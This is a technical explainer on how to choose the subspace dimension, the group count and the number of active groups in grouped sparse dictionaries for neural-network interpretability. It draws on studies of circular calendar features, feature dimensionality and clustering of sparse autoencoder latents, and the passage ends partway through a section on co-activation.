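# Choosing subspace dimension and group count in structured sparse dictionaries

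## What a grouped sparse dictionary is and which numbers must be set

A grouped sparse dictionary expresses each internal signal of a neural network as a sum of a few pieces from a large learned set, in the hope that each piece matches something a person can recognise, such as a day of the week or the lighting in a photograph. Each piece can vary along several directions, whereas in a sparse autoencoder, an older and more common tool, each piece has only one.

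The idea of switching variables on and off in groups comes from statistics and signal processing, and interpretability researchers have recently applied it to large models. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train what they call block-sparse featurizers, mainly on vision models. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) work with language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. For both methods, researchers must choose before training how many directions each group has, how many groups there are and how many can be active at once.

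### Activations, superposition and the ordinary sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a network computes a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. The activation's length d depends on the network. It is 768 in the language model GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the larger Mistral-7B. Single coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things.

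The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". In the simplest model, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

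This interference does little harm when few features are active at once. In the smallest case Shi and colleagues discuss, two features share one dimension. When the features are rare enough, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the superposition. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results. Each coefficient and its direction together form a latent. Training minimises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, and keeps the list sparse with either a penalty on the size of the coefficients or a hard cap on how many can be nonzero. The list is much longer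 than the activation. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi use 24,576 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

### The grouped model

An SAE represents each feature as a line, and position on a line can express only more or less of one thing. Many concepts vary in more than one way. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) gives the example of a tree, which can vary in height, species and season and remain a tree. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the seven days of the week arranged in a circle in language models, which takes two dimensions to represent. The paper therefore restates superposition to say that an activation is a sum of sparse, low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another.

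Fel, Jacobs and colleagues write the model as

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon, \qquad z_g \in \mathbb{R}^b$$

Here x is the activation and S is the set of groups active on this input, a small subset of all G groups. The matrix $D_g$ holds the b directions of group g, each a d-dimensional vector. The group's code, $z_g$, contains b numbers that locate the activation within the group's subspace. The noise term ε is the part of x that the active groups don't account for. When b = 1, each group is a single direction and the model is the same as an ordinary SAE's, except that its codes can be negative, while most SAEs use a ReLU to keep them nonnegative.

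The model separates which features are present from where the input lies within each feature, whereas an SAE uses the same coefficients for both. Sparsity applies only to which features are present. Once a group is on, all b of its coordinates can vary freely.

The model also assumes that each feature fits inside a small linear subspace. A curve is one-dimensional because a single number locates a point on it, but if it bends through many directions of activation space, a small group will not contain it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues present the whole model as a hypothesis about how activations arise, and they suspect it would fit language and video badly, but Dalili and Mahdavi build on much the same hypothesis for language models.

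### How a group becomes active

The ideal code would reconstruct the activation well with few groups. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues derive a precise form of this trade-off from a simple prior, in which each group is independently active with probability π and an active code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. The most probable code then minimises half the squared error plus λ times the number of active groups, where

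$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right)$$

and σ² is the noise variance. The volume of the ball scales as R to the power b, so unless R is small, a group with more dimensions costs more to switch on and has to repay that cost in lower error.

Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, since it means searching over combinations of groups. Practical dictionaries use one of two shortcuts.

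Selection by norm is the simpler method. The encoder computes a code for every group and measures the group's strength by the code's length (Euclidean norm). It keeps the k longest codes unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't apply a ReLU to the separate coordinates, because that would restrict them to non-negative values. For b = 2, each code would then be confined to one quadrant of the plane, which contains only a quarter of a circle around the origin. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues train two dictionaries with this rule. The "vanilla" version learns the encoder and decoder separately, while the "Grassmannian" version reuses the decoder as the encoder and keeps the directions inside each group perpendicular and of unit length.

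Group lasso shrinkage replaces the fixed count with a threshold θ:

$$z_g \;\mapsto\; \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g \rVert},\, 0\right) z_g$$

If θ = 2, the rule multiplies a code of (3, 4), which has length 5, by 0.6. The result, (1.8, 2.4), has length 3 and points the same way. A code of (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5, below the threshold, so it becomes zero. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the code lengths. The number of active groups now varies from input to input, and k is an average measured afterwards. To control k, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues apply the penalty only while the number of active groups exceeds a target.

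### Why the subspace is the unit

Take a group with b = 2 and turn its two directions by 45 degrees within their common plane. A code that used to read (1, 0) now reads roughly (0.71, 0.71), and the group contributes exactly the same vector to the activation. In general, for any b × b rotation or reflection Q,

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$$

The length of the code is 1 before and after the turn, so selection by norm and group lasso shrinkage treat the group the same way. A penalty on separate coordinates would change, because the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41 even though the reconstruction stays the same. A selection rule that does not depend on the choice of axes can use only the length of a code.

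Training therefore determines the subspace a group spans but not the axes within it, however much data is used. An ordinary SAE has a milder ambiguity, since the order of its directions is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out. In a grouped dictionary, "the third coordinate of group 812" has no meaning by itself. To read a group, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues collect the vectors it contributes over many inputs and run a principal component analysis on them, which gives axes ordered by how much the contributions vary along each. The number of dimensions does not depend on the axes, so it makes sense to ask what b should be.

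### The three numbers and their budgets

The choices are the group dimension b, the group count G and the number of active groups k. (Published notation varies. Dalili and Mahdavi write r, K and s for these, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues switch in their appendix to k for the group dimension and ℓ for the number of active groups.)

Two products tie the choices together. The dictionary has Gb directions in total, which sets its size in memory: 24,576 directions of length 768 come to about 19 million numbers for the decoder, and a separate encoder needs as many again. Each input gets kb active coordinates, which is how many numbers describe one activation. Dalili and Mahdavi fix both products in their main GPT-2 comparison, at 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates. Every choice of b then dictates G and k:

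| Group dimension b | Group count G | Active groups k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary SAE) | 24,576 | 120 |
| 2 | 12,288 | 60 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 30 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 20 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 15 |

They chose b = 6. Compared with b = 2, this triples the number of dimensions in each group but leaves a third as many groups, and a third as many active on each input. If an activation combines 40 features, 20 groups cannot give each feature its own group.

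Fel, Jacobs and colleagues vary b while holding G and k fixed, so both budgets, total directions and active coordinates, grow with b. With 4,096 groups, raising b from 1 to 32 increases the number of directions from 4,096 to 131,072. They cap the growth at 160,000 directions and 400 active coordinates. The claim that larger groups do better can be true under this convention and false under fixed budgets, as it is for reconstruction error.

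### Why reconstruction error cannot choose

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on activations from the vision model DINOv3, using 96 settings for each of three designs. The share of variance explained on held-out data rose with G, k and b, so picking the dictionary that reconstructs activations best would favor larger values of all three.

Adding a direction to every group, another group, or another active slot cannot raise the best attainable error, because the dictionary can still produce every old reconstruction by leaving the addition unused. In the extreme case, one group with b = d reconstructs every activation perfectly but does not separate one feature from another.

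With the budgets fixed, the preference reverses and smaller groups do better. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its real activations, on a scale where 100% means no loss and 0% means doing as badly as when the activations are set to zero. With 12,288 directions and 120 active coordinates, groups of two scored 99.0%, groups of four 98.8%, groups of six 98.5% and groups of eight 98.4%. An ordinary SAE with the same budgets scored 99.5%.

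The gaps are small but in the expected direction. Suppose a dictionary has six directions and may use two at a time. Without groups, there are 15 possible pairs. If the directions are sorted into three groups of two, only three pairs remain. As long as both kinds of code allow negative values, every grouped code is also a valid ungrouped code, so grouping can only remove options.

Minimising the error therefore selects the largest b tried when G and k are fixed, and b = 1 when the budgets are fixed. Neither result depends on how many dimensions the network's features have. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues instead use description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a stated error.

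### Splitting and merging

A dictionary splits a feature when it spreads that feature over several latents or groups. For example, an SAE might have one latent for each day of the week, with their seven directions pointing to different places around a circle. Two directions would be enough to span the plane containing that circle.

The sparsity penalty accounts for the extra five. To reach a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions, the SAE needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. A latent that points directly at the spot needs a single coefficient of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general result for features spread evenly over a sphere: when the penalty is not too strong, adding another direction inside the feature's subspace always lowers the penalised loss, even though the existing directions already span it. Their proof covers penalties on coefficient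 size but not a hard cap. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, also found that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by tiling a curved feature with more latents. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 12 SAE latents dominated the representation of the months, compared with two groups in their own dictionary.

Splitting a feature across separate latents does more harm for some features than for others. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Spokes, not a Ring* that weekday representations behave like seven separate states arranged on a circle, with nothing meaningful in between. If so, seven latents describe the states quite well. But the order of the days is recorded only in the angles between the seven directions, so an analyst will miss it unless they compute those angles.

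The opposite error is merging, where several distinct features end up in one group. For example, French text, mentions of dogs and legal citations are unrelated features, and each might need only a single line. A group with b = 3 can span all three lines and reconstruct each feature exactly. The group's code has a large norm whenever any of the three is present, so you can't tell from the norm which one it is. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) observed merging in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using synthetic data where they knew every feature in advance. They found up to three linear features in one three-dimensional group.

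Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Three unrelated lines in one group are reducible by this definition, but a circle is not.

Groups tend to split features when b is too small and merge them when b is too large, but features can also split when b is large enough. In the same experiments, Jerpelea and Ananthram set b = 3, enough for the largest feature in their data, and some features still split. One was a rolled-up sheet, which was split between two groups covering nearly perpendicular parts of it. Added together, the two parts rebuild the sheet, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the split.

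## How many dimensions a feature has

Whether a group is too small or too large depends on the feature it holds, so choosing b starts with the dimension of the network's features. "Dimension" has two meanings here, and only one directly affects the choice of b.

### Intrinsic dimension and subspace dimension

A feature's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its feature-subspace dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains everything the feature contributes to the activation. For a straight line through the origin, both are 1. A circle around the origin also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate a point, but it spans a plane, so its feature-subspace dimension is 2. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1 as well, because distance along the curve locates a point, but it spans three dimensions.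 GPT-2's learned position embeddings form a helix, according to earlier work that Engels and colleagues cite.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put the distinction into a formula. A point on the feature is

$$m(\theta) = \gamma(\theta)\,V + \beta$$

where θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, the rows of V are perpendicular directions spanning the subspace, γ(θ) gives the point's position within that subspace, and β is a fixed offset that also lies in it. A group can hold the whole feature only if b is at least the number of rows in V. The number of coordinates in θ doesn't matter.

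An offset from the origin can add a dimension. If the plane of a circle misses the origin, the smallest linear subspace containing the circle has three dimensions. Variation in strength can also add a dimension. When Engels and colleagues examined the weekdays in GPT-2, the direction of greatest variation tracked how strongly the feature was present, and the circle appeared only in the second and third principal components. They describe the overall shape as a cone, which spans three dimensions.

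### When several dimensions make one feature

A two-dimensional cloud of points may be one feature or two features that happen to share a plane. The test for reducible features that Engels and colleagues propose separates these cases. Let u and v be the two parts of the rotated and shifted feature vector f, and p(u, v) their distribution over the inputs on which the feature is active. For a reducible feature, some rotation and shift meets either of two conditions:

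- It is separable: p(u, v) = p(u) p(v), so knowing one part gives no information about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- It is a mixture: on some fraction of the inputs v is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs occupy a region that doesn't overlap with these. Their example is a code for dog breeds with one direction per breed, only one of which is active at a time.

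If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces each with a matter of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts that any rotation can achieve:

$$S(f) = \min I(u; v)$$

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible:

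$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{n,\,c}\; P\left(|n \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(n \cdot f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

Here n is a direction, c is a shift, and ε controls the width of the band. The authors set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. On synthetic data, the best band caught 64% of the points in a distribution the authors judged a likely mixture and 18% in one they judged an unlikely mixture.

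The paper computes both indices only in two dimensions. For S it tries 1,000 rotation angles and estimates the mutual information on a 40 × 40 grid; for M it searches for the band by gradient descent. If a candidate feature has more dimensions, the paper averages the scores over several planes, each spanned by two neighbouring principal components. The indices can therefore identify a plane that doesn't split into one-dimensional features, but they don't measure how many dimensions a feature has. The ranking also depends on how the indices are combined. Multiplying S by 1 − M ranked the weekdays 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th among 1,000 candidates in GPT-2. A different combination ranked the months 105th.

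Under the mixture condition, a weekday feature consisting of exactly seven points at the corners of a heptagon is reducible, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the distribution. The feature can avoid being a mixture in the strict sense only if its values scatter around each day's point or fall between the days.

### The calendar circles and what they do

Engels and colleagues found circular features by clustering the latents of ordinary SAEs. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. The days and months also form circles in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

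Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" tested whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to calculate with them.

For the causal test, on Mistral and Llama, the authors reduced the activations at the token naming the day to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Because the intervention wipes out the rest of the activation, the result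 is fairly strong evidence that two dimensions are enough to convey the day to later layers.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. The average gap between the model's scores for the old and new answers was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane, where more negative means a stronger effect. When applied two layers earlier, the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03).

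Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle of months. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When they inserted the model's internal result for "6 + 8" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. The addition happens at layer 18 on the last token, but probes find no reliable circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the named day or month is on an earlier token and seems to serve as an input to the calculation.

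Feucht and colleagues also searched for the subspace at the last token that best carries the named day or month. They tried one to eight dimensions, and eight worked best for both, so a larger subspace might have worked better still. The result also doesn't show that eight dimensions are necessary, since a larger subspace usually does at least as well on such a test. Still, eight is far more than two, which shows how much the answer can depend on the token and on how success is judged.

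### Seven days can fill six dimensions

Even at the token that names the day, the average activations for the seven weekdays vary in more than two dimensions. Subtracting the mean of all seven from each average gives vectors that sum to zero, so they can span at most six dimensions. The averages that Gupta and colleagues use span all six.

The six dimensions have a natural order. Number the days m = 0 to 6. Any centred pattern over seven evenly spaced positions is a sum of three harmonics, each made of a cosine and a sine:

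$$\cos\frac{2\pi h m}{7}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi h m}{7}, \qquad h = 1, 2, 3$$

For days of the week, the first harmonic goes around once a week and gives the familiar circle. The second goes around twice, so consecutive days are about 103 degrees apart, and the third goes around three times. A fourth would only repeat the third in reverse. Each harmonic needs a plane, so the three together take six dimensions. Twelve months allow up to 11 dimensions, made up of five planes and one direction on which alternate months have opposite signs.

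Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a model would learn more than the first harmonic. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them, hardly at all on which months they are. The authors prove that simple word embeddings (one learned vector per word) trained on such statistics have principal components that are sines and cosines, in pairs of equal variance. If the association between words decays exponentially with the time between them, over a length σ, then for many evenly spaced words the variance of the nth harmonic is proportional to

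$$\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}$$

When σ is large, the first three harmonics have variances in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9. The slowest waves have the most variance, so a plot of the top two components shows a clean circle, and further components add ripples. The proof covers only word embeddings, but the paper also reports closely matching shapes inside large language models.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the pairing of eigenvalues for the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. The four largest eigenvalues formed two approximate pairs. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees around the first plane and 66 degrees around the second, close to the ideal 30 and 60. So the months occupy at least four dimensions in these embeddings.

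The intrinsic dimension of the weekdays may be lower than that of a circle. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle is continuous. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

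If the days are seven isolated points, their intrinsic dimension is zero, though their subspace can have six dimensions. Each day's representation may still vary in one dimension, along the line from the centre to that day. When a prompt was evenly split between two days ("Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the representation stayed near one day's line and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre.

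Gupta and colleagues found that the words before a weekday shift the representations of all seven days together. In web text, the scatter within a single day was 0.65 of the circle's radius. It fell to 0.23 when they put all seven days after the same words and subtracted the average. Skipping this step counts the shared shift as part of the weekday feature and gives too many dimensions.

### Four estimates from the same feature

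Since the harmonics shrink gradually, the number of dimensions depends on how one treats the small ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three weekday harmonics carry 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance, split evenly within each plane. The covariance matrix of the feature's codes then has the eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Four common estimates of its dimension give four different answers:

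| Estimate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the code matrix | Σλ / λ_max | 2.9 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 3.7 |
| Dimensions for 90% of the variance | smallest number of eigenvalues summing to 0.90 | 4 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = λ / Σλ | 4.5 |

The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the total, so it is the same whether the remaining variance is spread over four dimensions or forty. The participation ratio gives large eigenvalues more weight than small ones, while the entropy-based rank is more sensitive to the small ones. Counting the dimensions needed to reach a given share of the variance is the easiest measure to interpret, but the threshold is arbitrary. Here, a 95% threshold gives five dimensions and a 99% threshold gives six.

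The term "stable rank" can refer to different values, depending on whether it is computed from the codes or their covariance. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared entries) divided by its squared largest singular value. For the matrix of codes, with one row per input, this gives the 2.9 in the table. For the covariance matrix, the same formula squares the eigenvalues and gives 2.2. Fel and colleagues report the stable rank, the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank, and describe all three as statistics of the code covariance, so comparing numbers with theirs requires checking which matrix went into the formula.

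The variance a group would lose is more useful for choosing b than any of the ranks. In the example, a group of two directions loses 30%, a group of four loses 10% and a group of six loses nothing. How much loss is acceptable depends on what the small harmonics do in the network, which the eigenvalues don't measure.

### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

The clearest measurement of harmonics in a single learned group comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with curve-detecting neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a grouped dictionary with b = 16 on this model and found one group that stays active for curves at every orientation. They rotated synthetic curves through 360 degrees, recorded the group's contribution, and measured each harmonic's share of the variance.

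Higher harmonics need some care, because Fourier analysis can break any closed curve into harmonics, noise included. As a control, the authors kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed this through the same trained group:

| Share of variance | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own curve response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
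| Contribution of the group | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The noise is spread over hundreds of harmonics, with very little in the second and third, so their 18% and 12% are real structure in the network's response. This doesn't show that the network uses each harmonic separately, because any smooth response that isn't a pure sine wave has higher harmonics. There is some evidence that it uses the second separately. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Some of the network's curve neurons also respond the same way to both, and Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons read the second harmonic.

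Orientation has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the plane of its first harmonic holds only 59% of what this group contributes, and three planes hold 89%. If the planes are perpendicular and each harmonic splits its variance evenly between its two dimensions, the stable rank is about 3.4, but a group with b = 3 would lose about a third of the variance. Fel and colleagues report an average of about three dimensions for groups in DINOv3. This is also a stable rank, so those groups could likewise have substantial variance outside their top three dimensions.

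### Features that need one direction, and how few are known either way

Features at the other extreme need only one dimension (b = 1). Bhalla and colleagues treat them as the special case in which a feature is a ray, a fixed direction multiplied by a strength. Engels and colleagues list candidates from earlier work: the truth of a statement, the state of a square on an Othello board, and quantities such as latitude or year of birth.

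Some of the evidence that features are one-dimensional is weaker than it looks, often because it comes from linear probes, which predict a value from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A good probe shows that the value can be read off along one direction, but the feature may still extend in others. For example, Karkada and colleagues show that historical years lie on an open, rippled curve spread over many principal components, and that a linear probe can still recover the year, with an error that shrinks as it uses more of those components. Probes alone therefore can't justify giving years, or perhaps latitudes, a single direction.

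Nobody has a reliable count of how many features need one direction and how many need more. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 clusters of latents in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B by hand. The clear multi-dimensional features they found were the three calendar circles in GPT-2 and the two in Mistral. They can't say whether such features are rare, whether their method misses them, whether they failed to interpret some of them, or whether most have more than two dimensions and so don't show up in two-dimensional plots.

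Bhalla and colleagues are more confident and call curved features ubiquitous. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for age, temperature, weekday and colour, with colours on a bowl-shaped surface that encodes both hue and lightness. Moving activations along these shapes changed the model's outputs smoothly. But they started from concepts that vary along a scale or a cycle and wrote prompts to bring out that variation. Their result makes curved features likely for concepts of that type, but gives little evidence of how common they are among all the features a dictionary has to hold.

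Some curved features may have far too many dimensions for the groups in use today. Storan and colleagues reanalysed how language models represent stars and other objects in the night sky. A position on the sky has two coordinates, which a sphere in three dimensions can represent. In five of the seven models, they found further blocks of five and seven dimensions, the spherical equivalent of higher harmonics on a circle. Together with the three-dimensional block, these take up 15 dimensions.

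There are therefore few features of known shape in a language model to check a choice of b against, and several of them come from the calendar. Even these don't have one correct size. For the weekdays, a group of two, four or six dimensions could be right, depending on how much of the variance it should keep.

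## First estimates from clusters of ordinary SAE latents

Ordinary SAEs already exist for models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and using them takes the least compute of any way to get a first estimate of b and G. If an SAE has split a feature over several latents, clustering the latents should bring the pieces back together. The number of dimensions a cluster spans then suggests how large a group the feature needs, and the number of clusters suggests how many groups to train. Engels and colleagues clustered the latents of a published GPT-2 SAE using only CPUs, whereas their own SAEs for Mistral 7B took about 60 hours of storing activations and another 36 hours of training.

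### Clustering latents by direction

The pipeline that found the calendar circles has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of latent directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.
2. Sort the latents into clusters by similarity.
3. For each cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activations and rebuild each activation from that cluster's latents alone, setting all the others to zero. Skip any activation on which none of the cluster's latents is active.
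4. Run a principal component analysis on these partial reconstructions. Then inspect the plots by eye, or rank the clusters by the separability and mixture indices.

The simplest version of the second step links any two latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Latents in different clusters then have a cosine below the threshold, so the clusters should occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, as the grouped model assumes. An SAE tends to spread a circle over many latents, and neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so a chain of links can join latents on opposite sides of the circle even though their cosine is negative.

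Engels and colleagues first tried clustering latents on synthetic data containing two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and nearly every latent in use lay in one plane or the other. Clustering separated the two sets perfectly and recovered both circles, but they had set the number of clusters to two.

For GPT-2, they clustered the roughly 25,000 latents of a layer-7 SAE with spectral clustering, which divides a similarity graph into a number of parts that the user chooses in advance. They chose 1,000 clusters, with about 25 latents each on average. When they ranked the clusters by the product of the two indices, all three calendar clusters were in the top 30. When they ranked the clusters by each index separately and combined the ranks, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months only 105th. Someone who didn't already know about the calendar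 circles would have had to inspect about a hundred clusters to find all three using this combined ranking. Some of the top-ranked clusters are also harder to interpret, such as those for "such" and "B", which seem to be organised partly by the token that comes next.

The Mistral SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering. Instead, each latent was linked to its two nearest neighbours, links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 were dropped, and each remaining connected set was treated as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each, including one for the weekdays and one for the months.

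Neither 1,000 nor 2,700 is a measurement of G. The authors chose the first number. The second excludes every latent that has no link to another, but a grouped dictionary also needs room for those latents.

### How the threshold sets the answer

The number of clusters also depends on the threshold. Engels and colleagues varied it for Mistral and checked how closely any cluster matched the weekday cluster they had found. At low thresholds nearly all latents merged into one cluster, and at high thresholds each latent formed its own. The weekday cluster appeared only at intermediate thresholds, over a range they describe as reasonably stable. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

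A range that works for the weekdays may not work for other features. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with evenly spaced latents, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | one cluster |
| 7 | 51° | 0.62 | one cluster |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | five separate latents |
| 4 | 90° | 0 | four separate latents |

Every row describes the same circular feature, which needs a group with b = 2. The method finds it only if the SAE covers the circle with enough latents. With four or five, the method splits the circle into several one-dimensional features. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover the circle with five latents, but would also join many unrelated latents elsewhere in the dictionary.

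Bhalla and colleagues object more generally that clustering by direction works best on features that the SAE has split badly, and may miss the ones it has represented well. An SAE represents a feature most compactly when a few latents span its subspace and are active together. Those latents can be nearly perpendicular, so clustering by direction may not group them. An estimate of b from such clusters therefore comes from a biased sample of features.

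### Why the size of a cluster is not its dimension

The number of latents in a cluster tends to overestimate the group dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the difference in the published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They clustered the latent directions, kept clusters with more than three members, and counted the principal components needed to explain at least 80% of the variance within each cluster. The median ratio of cluster size to this count was 1.67 in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2. At the Mistral ratio, a cluster of ten latents would have about six dimensions.

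Part of the gap comes from the 80% cut-off. If all the directions in a cluster were perpendicular, none would be redundant, but about 80% of the dimensions would still be enough to capture 80% of the variance. The ratio would be between 1.25 and 1.5 for any cluster of four or more. Compared with this baseline, the typical Mistral cluster has mild redundancy and the typical GPT-2 cluster has somewhat more.

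The right divisor depends on the feature, so dividing every cluster's size by the median ratio would not fix the estimate. Twelve latents evenly spaced around a circle span two dimensions, a ratio of 6, but twelve perpendicular latents need nine dimensions to reach 80% of the variance, a ratio of about 1.3.

Cluster size also depends on how many latents the SAE may use at once. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations, each a sum of four features drawn from 256, with known subspaces of 1 to 16 dimensions. For each feature, they counted the SAE latents that made up 90% of the contributions within its subspace:

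| Latents active per input | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, each dimension takes about two latents, presumably because coefficients can't be negative and each axis needs one latent per direction. With 32, the latent counts for lower-dimensional features barely change, but the 16-dimensional feature spreads over hundreds of latents, and the SAE explains 47% of its variance instead of 93%. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which features are spread out this way.

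In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues picked out the latents that best explained each of several known features, such as age and colour, and added them one at a time. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the dimension of the feature's subspace, then levelled off. They call this dilution, meaning that several latents cover each part of the feature, and different but overlapping sets of latents are active in different parts. The total number of latents can be ten times the subspace dimension.

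The partial reconstructions from the third step of the pipeline are a better basis for choosing b than the latents' directions, because they weight each latent by how often and how strongly it is active. An analysis of the directions counts a latent that is almost never active as much as one that is constantly active. The eigenvalues of the reconstructions also show how much of the cluster's variance a group of two, four or six dimensions would lose. Variation in activation strength can still add a dimension, as it does for the cone-shaped weekday cluster in GPT-2.

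### Grouping latents by when they are active

Latents can also belong together because of when they are active, regardless of their directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a circle in a plot of activations is compatible with features that each have a single direction, because correlations among either the features' directions or their activations can produce the circle. On this view, a cluster that forms a circle need not be one multi-dimensional feature, and the dictionary's designer still has to choose whether to give it its own group.

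Simple counts of how often two latents are active together can mislead. Latents for "goal" and "referee" may often coincide only because both accompany a latent for football, and a latent that is active on nearly every input coincides with everything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each latent i gets the value $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $-1$ when it is not. Given the values of all the other latents, the log-odds that latent i is active are

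$$\log\frac{P(s_i = 1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

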